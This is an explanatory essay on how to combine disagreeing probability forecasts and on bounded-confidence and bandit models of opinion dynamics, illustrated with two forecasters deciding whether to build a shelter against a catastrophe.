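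The neutral point of 50% is often wrong, as they acknowledge. In their example, three friends in Southern California, where it is sunny 80% of the time, each give an 80% chance of sun on Saturday. Multiplying their odds gives 98%, though none of them has learned anything about Saturday. Using 80% as the neutral point instead keeps the forecast at 80%. For a rare catastrophe, the neutral point might be 1% or less, so A shouldn't treat the 0.5% in the table as the right result of multiplication for her case.

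Even with the right starting probability, multiplying can count evidence twice. This happens if A and B have both read the same report, or if they repeat the exchange. With a starting probability of 5%, they both move to 8.8% after the first exchange. If they then treat each other's 8.8% as fresh evidence, they move to 15%, although neither has learned anything new.

Independence can fail even when people share no data. Suppose two engineers expect a component to fail 1% of the time, but each tests a separate batch and finds that 10% fail. The next component has about a 10% chance of failing, but the formula gives 55%. Each batch is evidence about the next component only because it is evidence about the failure rate. Easwaran and colleagues accept that synergy seems inappropriate when people are estimating chances in this way. When forecasts rest on counts of similar cases, the right method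 is to pool the cases, as Babic and colleagues do. Multiplication may be appropriate when forecasts rest on clues about the particular catastrophe.

*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) identifies cases in which laypeople can also use the rule, resolving a disagreement between experts by multiplying. A layperson with no evidence of her own would still need to know roughly what the experts' priors were and how much of their evidence they shared.

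### Formal objections to averaging

If A and B do have the same evidence, multiplying is out and averaging looks natural again. The trouble is that forecasts come in related sets, and averaging can disturb the relations between them. In the earlier example of a dangerous technology, A gives it a 50% chance of arriving and a 40% chance of causing the catastrophe if it does, while B's figures are 20% and 10%:

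| Outcome | A | B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology arrives, catastrophe | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| Technology arrives, no catastrophe | 30% | 18% | 24% |
| Technology does not arrive | 50% | 80% | 65% |

If A adopts 11% for the catastrophe and keeps her other figures, her three probabilities add up to 91%. B's add up to 109% if B does the same. Jehle and Fitelson raise this problem for people who are peers on some claims but not on others, and so average only some of their probabilities. They propose changing the remaining figures as little as possible to bring the total to 100%, which for A means adding 4.5 percentage points to each of the other two.

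Averaging all three rows restores coherence today but not over time. Suppose A and B average and later learn that the technology has arrived. Their forecast of catastrophe becomes 11/35, or 31%. If they learn the news before averaging, A is at 40% and B at 10%, so they settle on 25%. The same opinions and news lead to different forecasts depending on whether the averaging or the news comes first. In Jehle and Fitelson's example, the two orders give 59% and 51%.

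Jehle and Fitelson suggest that a defender of equal weight could settle for coming *close* to the midpoint, as Christensen's wording allows. In their example, the joint forecast has to miss the midpoint by more than 6.25 percentage points on some claim, and in other examples they found, by more than ten. A tolerance of six points may be acceptable around 50%, but around 11% it would allow anything from 5% to 17%, which is too loose to guide a decision about the shelter. The defender also has to choose whether both people should reach the same figure or move the same distance.

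McCutcheon (2019), in *What the "Equal Weight View" is*, criticises Jehle and Fitelson's argument but accepts that splitting the difference is prone to incoherence over time, a result he credits to Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera. He adds that proper Bayesian updating comes close to splitting the difference in some special cases, so it remains open whether splitting the difference can serve as an approximation more generally.

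Someone who averages because she doesn't know whose model is right has a better reply. A had given the technology a 50% chance of arriving and B only 20%, so its arrival is evidence for A's model. A's weight should rise from 50% to 0.50/0.70, or 71%, which makes the weighted average 0.71 × 40% + 0.29 × 10%, or 31%. On this interpretation, averaging first gives the right answer. The 25% comes from going back to equal weights after an event to which A had given a higher probability.

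The same reply helps with an objection about independence. Easwaran and colleagues describe two people who both regard two coin tosses as independent. One gives heads a 1/3 chance on each toss and the other gives it 2/3. Averaging their probabilities for the four possible results gives two heads a 5/18 chance, more than the 1/4 it would have if the tosses were independent. If the first coin then lands heads, the averaged forecast of heads on the second rises from 1/2 to 5/9, though both people consider the tosses independent.

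The philosopher Carl Wagner answers that one should obviously average the chances of heads first and then work out the combinations. Easwaran and colleagues agree that this is sometimes right, but object that the averaging rule doesn't specify when to do it. Yet if one of the two people has the correct chance and nobody knows which, a first head does make a second more likely, because it is evidence for the estimate of 2/3. A and B might likewise each regard two risks as unrelated, with A putting both at 20% and B putting both at 2%. If one occurs, a reader who had averaged their forecasts would raise her estimate for the other from 11% to 18%, and she would be right to do so.

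Order can also matter when all the opinions concern a single claim, because a forecaster who averages with others one at a time gives half the weight to the last one. Suppose a third forecaster, C, puts the catastrophe at 8%. If A averages with B and then with C, she goes to 11% and then 9.5%. If she averages with C first, she goes to 14% and then 8%. Averaging all three forecasts at once gives 10%.

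The philosopher Stewart Cohen replies that she should keep a running average of the forecasts of everyone she has met. After reaching 11% with B, she would give C only a third of the weight and arrive at 10%. Easwaran and colleagues object that she would have to remember how many people had already influenced each of her beliefs. That would be hard in ordinary life, but not for a forecasting panel that stores every answer.

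A stored list of answers doesn't help when the opinions are about different claims. Pettigrew and Weisberg imagine someone who reads two columnists on different election races and adjusts her related beliefs after each column. In a case they work through, she starts with a 30% chance that both candidates win. One columnist gives the first candidate 80%, and the other gives the second candidate 60%. If she averages, she ends up at 46% or 48% that both win, depending on which column she reads first. If she multiplies odds, she gets 62% in either order, because the order of multiplication makes no difference.

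Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that multiplication is the only rule that makes the order of opinions irrelevant and also meets four conditions. The result must rise as the reader's own probability rises (at least when the columnist says 50%), must not jump, must not depend on who holds which opinion, and must stay at 50% when both people are at 50%. The last condition makes 50% the neutral point, which suits rare risks badly. Dividing by a fixed starting probability breaks that condition but keeps the order irrelevant, since it is still multiplication. Pettigrew and Weisberg also accept that order should sometimes matter, for example when a pundit gives wild answers because he is annoyed at being consulted second.

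One problem with rules based on odds is that their results depend on how people divide up the possibilities. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of someone who has no idea when Bob's birthday is. Alice tells this person it is either 8 or 9 April, with a 50% chance of each. If the person considers only whether it is 8 April, Alice's 50% counts as no information, and their probability stays at 1 in 365. To use Alice's information, they have to apply the rule to all the dates at once.

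Multiplying A's and B's forecasts gives a 0.5% chance of catastrophe if the only outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, but 0.9% with the three outcomes in the table. The geometric mean changes less, from 6.7% to 6.8%. Applied to all three outcomes, it also gives a 21% chance of catastrophe once the technology arrives, whether A and B combine their forecasts before or after they learn that it has arrived.

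### Why averaging often helps

None of these objections shows that an averaged forecast is inaccurate. If A forecasts p and B forecasts q, and x is 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

[(p − x)² + (q − x)²] / 2 − [(p + q)/2 − x]² = (p − q)² / 4

The average of two forecasts has a lower, and so better, Brier score than the mean of their separate scores. The gain is a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts, whether or not the event happens. For forecasts of 20% and 2%, it is 0.18² / 4, or 0.0081.

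The geometric mean of odds has a matching guarantee under the *logarithmic score*, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 6.7% scores 0.053 higher than the mean of A's and B's logarithmic scores, whether or not the catastrophe happens. Under the Brier score, 6.7% would do worse than the mean of their scores if the catastrophe happened. If A expects to be judged by one of these scores, A has some reason to choose the average that goes with it.

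Forecasters who give their own opinion somewhat more weight still get most of the gain from moving, but they lose a lot of accuracy if they ignore the other person. If A and B each keep two thirds of the weight on their own forecast, they end up at 14% and 8%, and their mean Brier score improves by 0.0072, or 89% of the full gain. If they each keep nine tenths, they get 36% of it.

The average of two forecasts can't beat both forecasters on a single yes-or-no event, but it can on a date. Suppose A expects the technology in 2040 and B in 2060, so their average is 2050. If it arrives in 2048, A is wrong by 8 years, B by 12, and the average by only 2. If it arrives in 2070, A is wrong by 30 years, B by 10, and the average by 20, which is the mean of their errors. When error is measured in years, the average's error is smaller than the mean of their errors only if the truth falls between the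 two estimates, and smaller than both errors only if it falls in the middle half of the gap. Under squared error, the average's error is smaller than the mean of theirs even if the technology arrives in 2070, because squaring gives A's 30-year miss more weight.

The same reasoning applies to probabilities over many forecasts, where the target is the probability that the best use of the evidence would give. If that probability is 8%, A is 12 points too high, B is 6 points too low, and their average is 3 points too high. If it is 1%, A is 19 points too high, B is 1 point too high, and their average is 10 points too high.

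A should follow whichever forecaster she thinks is better, instead of averaging the two forecasts, only when she has good evidence of a substantial difference in skill or when the two are likely to make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent and neither leans consistently high or low, the plain average is more accurate than the better forecaster unless the other's errors are typically more than 1.7 times as large. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that limit falls to 1.3.

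### When to push the combined forecast further

When people have separate evidence, the average of their forecasts is often too moderate, because each person has seen only part of the evidence. *Extremizing* means moving the average closer to 0 or 1 to correct for this.

Easwaran and colleagues give a case where the correction is clearly right. Three people pool what they know and agree on 70%. Two of them then gather evidence independently, and each comes back at 80%. The third should now be at 87%, because each of the other two has evidence that the other hasn't seen.

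How far to push depends on how much the evidence overlaps. If G is the geometric mean of the odds, and the opinions are worth m independent ones, a reasonable rule is

combined odds = O₀ × (G / O₀)^m

With m = 1, the result is the geometric mean. With two forecasters and m = 2, it is the full combination of independent evidence. Easwaran and colleagues suggest a similar adjustment for five partly dependent opinions worth three independent ones, giving each an exponent of 3/5. For two forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the earlier formula for the effective number of opinions gives m = 1.33:

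| Shared starting probability | m = 1 | m = 1.33 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.7% | 12% | 34% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 2.9% | 0.5% |

The correction moves the forecast away from the starting probability, which isn't always toward the nearer end of the scale. Someone who extremizes by raising the odds to a power, without dividing out a starting probability, assumes a start of 50% and pushes every forecast below 50% toward zero. If A and B started at 1%, this method would wrongly lower their forecast to 2.9%, and they would leave the shelter unbuilt. The correct adjustment would raise the forecast to 12%.

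Extremizing also magnifies errors that everyone shares. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which later happened. Squaring the odds would have lowered their forecast to 0.06%. An organisation with hundreds of resolved forecasts can measure whether its averages have been too cautious and adjust by the right amount. A and B have no such record for catastrophes, so they should extremize their average only if they know they worked from different evidence.

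### Matching the rule to the case

Once A and B have shared all their evidence, neither has any left to add, so the choice is between the two averages. The plain average is suitable if they disagree about which of two models is right, and the geometric mean if they accept the same model but judge the strength of the evidence differently. Both averages are above 5%, so they should build the shelter.

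| Situation | Rule | Result for 20% and 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Same evidence, two incompatible models, no reason to prefer either | Average the probabilities | 11% |
| Same evidence, same model, different judgments of its strength | Take the geometric mean of the odds | 6.7% |
| Independent evidence about this one event, known starting probability | Multiply the odds and divide by the starting odds | 34% from 1%, 8.8% from 5%, 0.5% from 50% |
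| Partly overlapping evidence | Push the geometric mean away from the starting probability | 7.3% from 5%, if the opinions are worth 1.33 independent ones |
| Forecasts based on counts of comparable cases | Pool the cases, counting shared ones once | 3.6% for 2 in 10 and 2 in 100 with no overlap |
| B has all of A's evidence and more, and judges it as well as she does | Adopt B's forecast | 2% |
| Estimates of a date or quantity, with errors likely in both directions | Average the estimates | Not applicable |

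## Bounded-confidence models of repeated exchange under noisy evidence

Suppose A and B join a panel that forecasts the same risk every quarter. Before each forecast, the members read new reports, some of them mistaken, and look at one another's latest figures. Researchers usually study such groups by computer simulation, and Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause developed the best-known model in a series of papers from 2002 onward.

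### Averaging with people who nearly agree

Each simulated person, or *agent*, has an opinion between 0 and 1. In every round, each agent adopts the average of all opinions within a fixed distance of its own, including its own. This distance is the *confidence threshold*, written ε. Agents ignore everyone further away, an assumption called *bounded confidence*.

Kurz and Rambau (2011), in *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics*, work through an example with twelve agents and an ε of ten percentage points. Two agents start at 0%, two at 40%, two at 80%, and one at each other multiple of ten in between. Neighbouring agents are at most ten points apart, so a chain links the whole group. But averaging pulls agents toward the crowded positions, and the chain breaks. After three rounds there are clusters at about 5%, 40% and 75%, and single agents at 20% and 60%. All the gaps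 are now wider than ten points, so nobody moves again.

With only A and B, the model has two possible results. If ε is less than 18 points, they never listen to each other, and if it is 18 or more, they both move to 11% at once. A third forecaster, C, who starts at 8%, makes the outcome depend more delicately on ε:

| Threshold ε | After one round (A, C, B) | Final forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20%, 5%, 5% | A at 20%, B and C at 5% |
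| 12 points | 14%, 10%, 5% | all at 9.7% |
| 18 points | 10%, 10%, 10% | all at 10% |

With a threshold of ten points, C joins B and leaves A more isolated than before. If the threshold is twelve, C takes account of both A and B and draws them together, although they start too far apart to influence each other directly. Nobody on a real panel could say which of these two thresholds they were using.

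The philosopher Igor Douven, who first applied the model to peer disagreement, assumes that an agent regards its neighbours as its peers. This is convenient for a simulation but a poor way to choose peers. If A stops counting B as a peer because his forecast is 18 points from hers, she is using her own forecast to judge his reliability, which violates the independence principle.

### Adding evidence about the truth

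In the model so far, agents learn only from one another, so where they end up depends entirely on where they began. In 2006, Hegselmann and Krause added a true value that the agents are trying to find. Each new opinion now has a social part and an evidential part:

new opinion = α × (mean of opinions within ε) + (1 − α) × truth

The *social weight*, α, is the share of an agent's new opinion that comes from existing opinions, including the agent's own. Some of the mathematical papers use α for the share that comes from evidence, so their high values correspond to low values here. The agents don't know the true value, but their research draws their opinions toward it, and the formula describes this effect.

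Douven and Kelp illustrate the effect of evidence with 25 agents and a threshold of 0.1. The agents split into separate clusters without evidence, but they all converge on the truth when they receive evidence, with the truth at 0.75 and a social weight of 0.5.

If everyone receives evidence, the largest error in the group shrinks to at most α times its previous size in each round. This is because an average of several opinions can't be further from the truth than the worst of them, and the evidence then removes a share 1 − α of the remaining error. Hegselmann and Krause proved that such a group always reaches the truth, however little weight its members give to the evidence.

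Hegselmann and Krause also conjectured that all group members who receive evidence, called *truth seekers*, converge on the truth even if other members, called *ignorants*, receive none. Kurz and Rambau proved this for cases where truth seekers always give the evidence at least some minimum weight, and all agents give at least some minimum weight to each opinion within their confidence range. The ignorants may not converge on the truth.

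One of Kurz and Rambau's examples fits A and B exactly. Suppose the true value is 10%, ε is ten points, and A gives half the weight to evidence while B receives none. A moves toward the true value, from 20% to 15%, 12.5% and 11.25%. B's 2% is now less than ten points away, so she begins to count it, and her next forecast is 8.3%. B starts to count hers too, and rises to 6.6%. From then on, both climb toward 10%. If B had started at 0.01%, A would have come within a hundredth of a point of the true value before his forecast pulled hers away from it.

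A forecaster can be very close to the truth and still move away from it for a while. Kurz and Rambau show that the number of agents, the threshold and the weights are not enough to set a time limit for convergence. If the true value had been 15%, A would have settled there and B would have stayed at 2% forever.

### Douven's simulations with noisy evidence

Evidence about real risks contains errors. In 2010, Douven added random noise to the model:

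new opinion = α × (mean of opinions within ε) + (1 − α) × (truth + random error up to ζ)

The *noise*, ζ, is the largest error a piece of evidence can contain. Every agent draws a new error in every round, and all values between −ζ and +ζ are equally likely.

Douven compared a steadfast group with a conciliatory one, and Douven and Kelp present the results for 25 agents with noise of 0.2. The steadfast agents have a threshold of 0 and a social weight of 0.5, so each averages its last opinion with its latest evidence and ignores everyone else. The conciliatory agents have a threshold of 0.1 and a social weight of 0.9, so they give the latest evidence only a tenth of the weight.

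The steadfast agents got moderately close to the truth sooner but then kept jumping around it, while the conciliatory agents approached more slowly and ended up much closer on average. Douven concluded that there is no general answer to how peers should respond to disagreement, because speed matters more in some inquiries and accuracy in others.

Listening to others also made agents more accurate but slower in other versions of the model. Riegler and Douven (2009), in *Extending the Hegselmann–Krause Model III*, report this result for agents that moved around a grid and spoke only to those nearby. In a further version, agents looked for a true theory instead of a number. They chose among 65,536 theories in a simple logical language and listened to agents whose theories differed from their own in only a few places. The result was the same, according to Douven and Kelp.

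Giving some agents' opinions more weight than others' made no significant difference to speed or accuracy, even when some agents had much better evidence. This result is harder to accept, because if A knew that B's evidence was much better than hers, she should clearly give his forecast more weight. Douven and Kelp suspect that the model is too simple to represent reputation realistically, which seems right.

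### Where the speed and accuracy come from

Douven's two groups differ in whether they listen to one another and in how much weight they give to new evidence. The separate effect of each difference can be calculated from the rule, and the figures here come from that calculation rather than from simulations.

Take an agent who listens to nobody:

1. If its error is e, its error in the next round will be αe + (1 − α)u, where u is the random error in the new evidence.
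2. Since u is zero on average, the expected error shrinks by a factor of α each round. At α = 0.5 it halves in one round, and at α = 0.9 it takes about 6.6 rounds to halve.
3. The variance of u is ζ²/3. In the long run, the variance v of the agent's error stops changing, so v = α²v + (1 − α)²ζ²/3.
4. Solving for v gives v = (ζ²/3)(1 − α)/(1 + α).

Suppose n agents are all within one another's confidence bounds. Their random errors partly cancel, so the variance of the group's average opinion is v/n. Each agent combines that average with its own new evidence, which makes the variance of its error α²v/n + (1 − α)²ζ²/3.

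The square root of the variance gives the typical size of an error. With ζ = 0.2, the long-run figures are:

| Social weight α | Rounds to halve the expected error | Typical error, alone | Typical error, 25 agents in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.067 | 0.058 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.026 | 0.012 |

Douven compared a lone agent at α = 0.5 with a group at α = 0.9, and most of the difference in accuracy comes from α. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 gives each new piece of evidence less weight, which cuts the lone agent's typical error from 0.067 to 0.026. Adding 24 peers within the agent's confidence bound lowers the error further, to 0.012.

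Peers help much less at α = 0.5, because half of each opinion comes from the agent's own latest evidence, and other agents' opinions can't cancel the error in that evidence. Even the 0.058 is probably too optimistic for Douven's threshold, because at α = 0.5 noise alone can make two agents' opinions differ by up to 0.2 in a single round, which would put some peers outside the threshold.

The loss of speed also comes from α. Suppose everyone starts 30 percentage points too high:

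| Round | Typical error, steadfast (points) | Typical error, conciliatory (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 27 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 18 |
| 15 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| 30 | 6.7 | 1.8 |

The conciliatory group takes 15 rounds to overtake the steadfast agents, or nearly four years for a panel that meets every quarter. A lone agent with α = 0.9 would be just as slow, so listening to peers doesn't cause the delay. Peers can even shorten it if some of them start too high and others too low, because their starting errors cancel.

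### The objection to Douven's comparison

Justin, Šešelja, Straßer and Trpin reached the same conclusion in simulations in 2025. When they gave conciliatory and steadfast agents the same social weight of 0.5, the trade-off disappeared. The conciliatory agents were at least as accurate as the steadfast ones, and speed depended mainly on α.

They also argue that a social weight of 0.9 misrepresents conciliation among scientists, because scientists who followed it would barely consider their own research. Douven has a partial defence, since some philosophers think the conciliatory view requires people to ignore their direct evidence once they know their peers' opinions. But the view allows A to average her forecast with B's this quarter without discounting next quarter's reports, because how far she trusts B and how quickly she reacts to news are separate choices.

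The published descriptions of Douven's settings also conflict. De Langhe (2012), in *Peer disagreement under multiple epistemic systems*, gives a social weight of 0.5 for both groups and reports reproducing the trade-off. Douven and Kelp give 0.9 for the conciliatory group. The 0.9 figure fits the calculation better, because at 0.5 the largest expected error in either group would at least halve every round, so the groups could differ little in speed.

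Justin and colleagues also object that Douven's agents, in both groups, give new evidence the same weight however much they have already seen. Suppose an agent starts at 0.5, with a social weight of 0.5, and receives readings of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The last reading counts for as much as everything before it, so the agent ends up at 0.7, whereas the four readings average 0.6.

In their modified version, agents remember some of their earlier readings and average them with the new one. The noise also follows a normal distribution, in which small errors are more common than large ones. With Douven's original social weights, the trade-off between speed and accuracy remained but was weaker, and the steadfast agents' estimates fluctuated less.

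An unlimited memory would improve accuracy more. With noise of 0.2, an agent who keeps a plain average of all its readings matches the steadfast agents' long-run accuracy after three rounds and continues to improve. If 25 agents pooled all their readings, they would be more accurate after four rounds than the conciliatory agents ever become. This is a strong argument for A and B's panel to exchange the contents of the reports along with the forecasts. A fixed weight on the newest evidence makes more sense if the true value can change, because old readings then go out of date.

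Douven's conclusion is therefore too broad. Although his simulations show that a forecaster who reacts strongly to each new report will be quicker but less steady than one who reacts weakly, they don't show that listening to a peer slows a forecaster down. Justin and colleagues later built a model that separates what scientists believe from what they choose to investigate. In that model, conciliation can do harm for a different reason.

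### Noise that brings a group together

Noise can also affect the opinions themselves, because people change their minds for unrelated reasons or misunderstand one another. In a bounded-confidence model without evidence, a little such noise can unite a divided group. Su, Chen and Hong (2015), in *Noise Leads to Quasi-Consensus of Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, proved that if the noise never exceeds half the confidence threshold ε, all the opinions eventually lie within ε of one another and stay there.

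Small random shifts make the separate clusters drift until they eventually come within the confidence threshold ε of one another and merge. Once all agents are within ε of one another, they compute the same average. If noise then moves each agent by at most ε/2 in either direction, no two agents can end up more than ε apart, so the group stays together. If the noise can exceed ε/2 in both directions, it will keep breaking the group up, though the proof of this assumes that ε is at most one third. In a simulation by Su and colleagues, 20 agents with a threshold of 0.2 formed three groups without noise but merged into one when the noise was 0.02.

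This could happen to A and B even with a threshold of ten points. But the proof guarantees only that they will meet eventually, which may be too late to be useful. Their agreement would also be weak evidence about the risk. Su and colleagues show that the merged group repeatedly drifts across the whole range from 0 to 1. Without evidence to constrain their forecasts, A and B could agree on 5% one year and 60% many years later without learning anything about the catastrophe in between.

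Evidence prevents this drifting, even if only one agent receives it. In a follow-up, *Free Information Flow Benefits Truth Seeking*, Su and Yu (2017) proved that if the noise is small enough, a single truth seeker can bring the whole group near the truth. Without noise, agents who receive no evidence and start too far away never get there.

How close the agents get to the truth depends on how many of them are truth seekers. If half the group are truth seekers who give the evidence half the weight, and the noise is at most an eighth of the confidence threshold ε, everyone ends up no further from the truth than five times the noise. With one truth seeker among 20 agents and a threshold of 0.2, the theorem applies only if the noise is at most about 0.3 percentage points, and it guarantees only that everyone will come within about 13 points of the truth. The group may do better, but the guarantee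 is of little use to forecasters trying to distinguish 2% from 11%.

The effect of noise also depends on its source. *Noise and opinion dynamics* (Steiglechner, Keijzer and colleagues, 2024) compared four kinds of noise in a related model where agents meet in pairs. Noise can affect whom agents listen to, how they hear the other's opinion, how they react to a conversation, or what they think independently of any conversation. Even very small amounts of noise often prevented clusters that would form without it. Noise could produce agreement if agents were moderately willing to listen to different opinions, but the conditions varied greatly with the kind of noise.

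Steiglechner and colleagues also applied the model to survey data on concern about climate change, where most people began on the concerned side. With the right mixture of misheard opinions and reluctance to listen to opinions far from one's own, the group converged on high concern. The other kinds of noise didn't have this effect. If most of a group started out wrong, the same process could presumably lead the group to agree on the wrong answer.

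The five clusters in Kurz and Rambau's example are fragile. In a real panel, small misunderstandings and changes of mood would tend to bring members' opinions close enough to influence one another, so a panel that stays divided for years is probably divided by something other than a fixed confidence threshold.

### When each side has its own truth

All these models have a single true value. De Langhe instead divides the agents among several *epistemic systems*, which are sets of standards for turning evidence into beliefs. For example, economists who look for statistical regularities and economists who look for exceptionless laws might form different expectations from the same data.

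In De Langhe's simulation, 100 agents belong to four systems, whose true values are 0.14, 0.37, 0.62 and 0.86. Agents can apply a smaller threshold to members of other systems than to members of their own. De Langhe tried many combinations of the two thresholds, running each ten times for 1,000 rounds. The members of each system still converged, but not always on their own system's true value. Averaging across systems reduced accuracy, so agents could safely use a large threshold within their own system only if they used a smaller one for outsiders.

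This follows largely from giving each system its own true value, since agents who average with others seeking a different value are pulled away from their own. If all the agents are within reach of one another, the evidence is exact, and the social weight is 0.5, the average opinion is about 0.50, the mean of the four true values. Members of the system with the lowest true value then end up at about 0.32 instead of 0.14.

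The catastrophe will either happen or it won't, so the truth is the same for A and B. De Langhe's model fits them better if they have unknowingly answered different questions, in which case averaging would distort both figures.

It could also be that each forecaster is reasonable by their own system's standards. A natural response is that people who use different standards aren't peers, so they needn't average their forecasts. De Langhe replies that people can't easily tell who shares their standards, because someone's reasons for using a method may depend on their whole intellectual history. He adds that the problem would return at a higher level, since A would still have to decide how to respond to capable people who reject her standards. This is a good reason not to treat a difference in method as settling the disagreement, though it isn't evidence that either forecast is accurate.

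### The restaurant bill and Olsson's alternative

The Hegselmann-Krause model mishandles Christensen's restaurant bill case, because two friends who calculated shares of $43 and $45 would both adopt $44 if the difference between their figures fell within the model's confidence threshold. The philosopher Erik Olsson regards this as a serious failure, and Douven himself acknowledged that the result is counterintuitive.

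Douven criticized Christensen for recommending that the friends become less confident without explaining what they should do next. If each friend becomes only 60% sure of their own answer, they still disagree.

Olsson proposes a different simulation, called Laputa, to deal with both problems. Each agent has a degree of confidence in a claim and a degree of trust in every source, and it updates both using Bayes' theorem. If a trusted source reports something the agent thought unlikely, the agent becomes less confident in its own view, but it also trusts the source less.

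A case with invented numbers shows why both fall. John is 90% sure that the share is $43. He thinks that Mary is equally likely to be someone who gets such sums right 90% of the time or 70% of the time, so his trust in her is 80%. For simplicity, $43 and $45 are the only possible answers. Mary says $45:

1. If the share is $43, Mary has made a mistake, which John thought had a 20% chance. The probability that the share is $43 and she says $45 is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.
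2. If the share is $45, she is right. The probability of that combination is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.
3. John's confidence in $43 should therefore fall to 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%.
4. A wrong answer is more likely from the less reliable Mary, and John still thinks that she is probably wrong. His trust in her falls from 80% to about 77%.

Olsson calls this conciliatory with a small steadfast element, because John admits that he may be wrong but also considers that Mary may be. John's loss of trust in Mary depends on his own answer, which a strict supporter of the independence principle would not allow. But Mary reasons about him in the same way, and over many disagreements both could lose trust in each other without anyone checking a sum.

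In Olsson's first experiment, John and Mary each start 90% confident in their own answers and keep stating them as long as they are more than 70% confident. Neither redoes the sum, and both gradually lose confidence until they stop talking. Their average confidence in the right answer doesn't change, because John loses as much as Mary gains. In the second experiment, they recheck their sums every round. Over 10,000 runs of 30 rounds each, their average confidence in the right answer rises from 0.5 to 0.655.

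The comparison suggests that talking didn't make the pair more accurate on average unless they also went back to the evidence. However, the first experiment is flawed because John becomes less confident each time Mary repeats her answer, even though she hasn't done any more arithmetic.

Laputa also has a problem with forecasts of rare events. Its agents can report that a claim is true or false, or say nothing. A, at 20%, and B, at 2%, both think the catastrophe probably won't happen, so each would report that it won't. If they trust each other at 80%, A's probability falls to 5.9% and B's falls to 0.5%. B becomes less worried after hearing from A, even though A thought the catastrophe was more likely than B did.

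The model works better if the claim is about the evidence, such as "the reports support 20% rather than 2%". A could begin 80% sure of this and B 20% sure, a disagreement that Laputa can represent. Olsson doesn't think one model is best for everything, and accepts that averaging is natural in other cases. For A and B, averaging suits the quantities they can measure, and a Bayesian model suits the question of which of them has read the reports correctly.

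### What the model can represent about a catastrophe

In Douven's model, an opinion can be an estimate of a quantity or a degree of confidence in a claim. Justin and colleagues ask what the fixed true value would be in the second case. If the claim is that a catastrophe will happen, the true value is 1 or 0. Evidence that varied randomly around that value would soon settle the question, but nobody has such evidence about a catastrophe decades away.

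The true value could instead be the probability someone would reach by making the best use of all the evidence. That is a sensible target for A and B, but they don't receive a noisy reading of it every quarter. A new report may describe an accident or a safety test, and each of them has to work out what it implies about the catastrophe. The model leaves out that step, where most of their disagreement lies. It fits better when people repeatedly measure something stable, such as how often a component fails or how much a safeguard costs.

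More elaborate versions come closer to a forecaster's situation. *Mis- and Disinformation in a Bounded Confidence Model* (Douven and Hegselmann, 2021) describes one in which agents divide their confidence among several hypotheses, update it on evidence, and then pool it with that of nearby agents. It describes another in which an agent's opinion can be a range, so A and B could agree on "somewhere from 2% to 20%". The paper itself adds agents who deceive others and agents who change their own confidence thresholds.

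Douven's noise can produce negative readings, which are impossible as probabilities, when the true value is close to zero. If the true value is 2% and ζ is 20 points, readings run from −18% to 22%. If the agents record every negative reading as zero, their average reading is about 6%. Averaging more readings or waiting longer would not remove this error, and it would lead them to build a shelter that is worth its cost only if the risk exceeds 5%.

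Assuming that everyone's errors are independent also makes peers look more useful than they usually are. If the errors in 25 agents' evidence have a correlation of 0.5 within each round, the typical error at a social weight of 0.9 rises from 0.012 to 0.021, not far below the 0.026 that an agent would have alone. No choice of threshold or social weight would reduce an error that all the reports share.

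A fixed threshold is awkward for small probabilities. With ε at ten points, a forecaster at 0.001% counts one at 10% as a neighbour, although their estimates differ ten-thousandfold, while forecasters at 50% and 61% ignore each other. Comparing odds by their ratio would avoid this. If agents listened to anyone whose odds were within a factor of ten of their own, A and B would still ignore each other, because their odds differ by a factor of about twelve. C, at 8%, would listen to both, and if agents averaged by taking the geometric mean of the odds, all three would end up at 7.2%.

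The behavior of real forecasters gives little support to a threshold on either scale. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups' median forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 12% and 2.13%, less than ten percentage points apart and about a factor of six apart in odds. Two agents with those forecasts would have agreed after one round under either threshold. The tournament's participants hardly moved in four months, so distance alone can't explain why they held firm.

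## Keeping rival forecasts in play while evidence is gathered

In Douven's simulations, every agent receives new evidence in every round, whatever that agent believes. In practice, people often get evidence only if someone looks for it. Suppose A's 20% rests on one way a safeguard could fail, and testing that safeguard properly would take a year. If A moves most of the way toward B and the rest of the panel, perhaps nobody will think the failure likely enough to justify a year's work, and the panel would then never find out whether she had been right.

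Something similar happened in medicine after 1954, when a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and worked on stomach acid instead. Palmer had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. It was sensible to believe such a large study, but nearly all the researchers who did so also stopped looking for bacteria, so the mistake lasted about 30 years. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall eventually identified the bacterium as the main cause of ulcers and won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

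### How early agreement can lock in a mistake

Philosophers study this problem with *bandit models*, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Agents choose between options with unknown success rates and learn about an option only when someone tries it. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal developed the version that Zollman applied to scientists in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007).

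Imagine a group of doctors with an old drug that works for exactly half of patients. A new drug works for either 50.1% or 49.9%, and the doctors don't know which. Each round has three steps:

1. Doctors who think the new drug is probably better give it to 1,000 patients each. The others use the old drug.
2. Each doctor shares the results with the colleagues they are linked to.
3. Everyone updates their confidence in the new drug by Bayes' theorem, using all the results they have seen.

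Doctors learn nothing new from prescribing the old drug, because they already know its success rate. If every doctor's confidence in the new drug falls below 50%, they all stop using it and get no new evidence about it, so the group keeps the old drug permanently, even if the new one is better.

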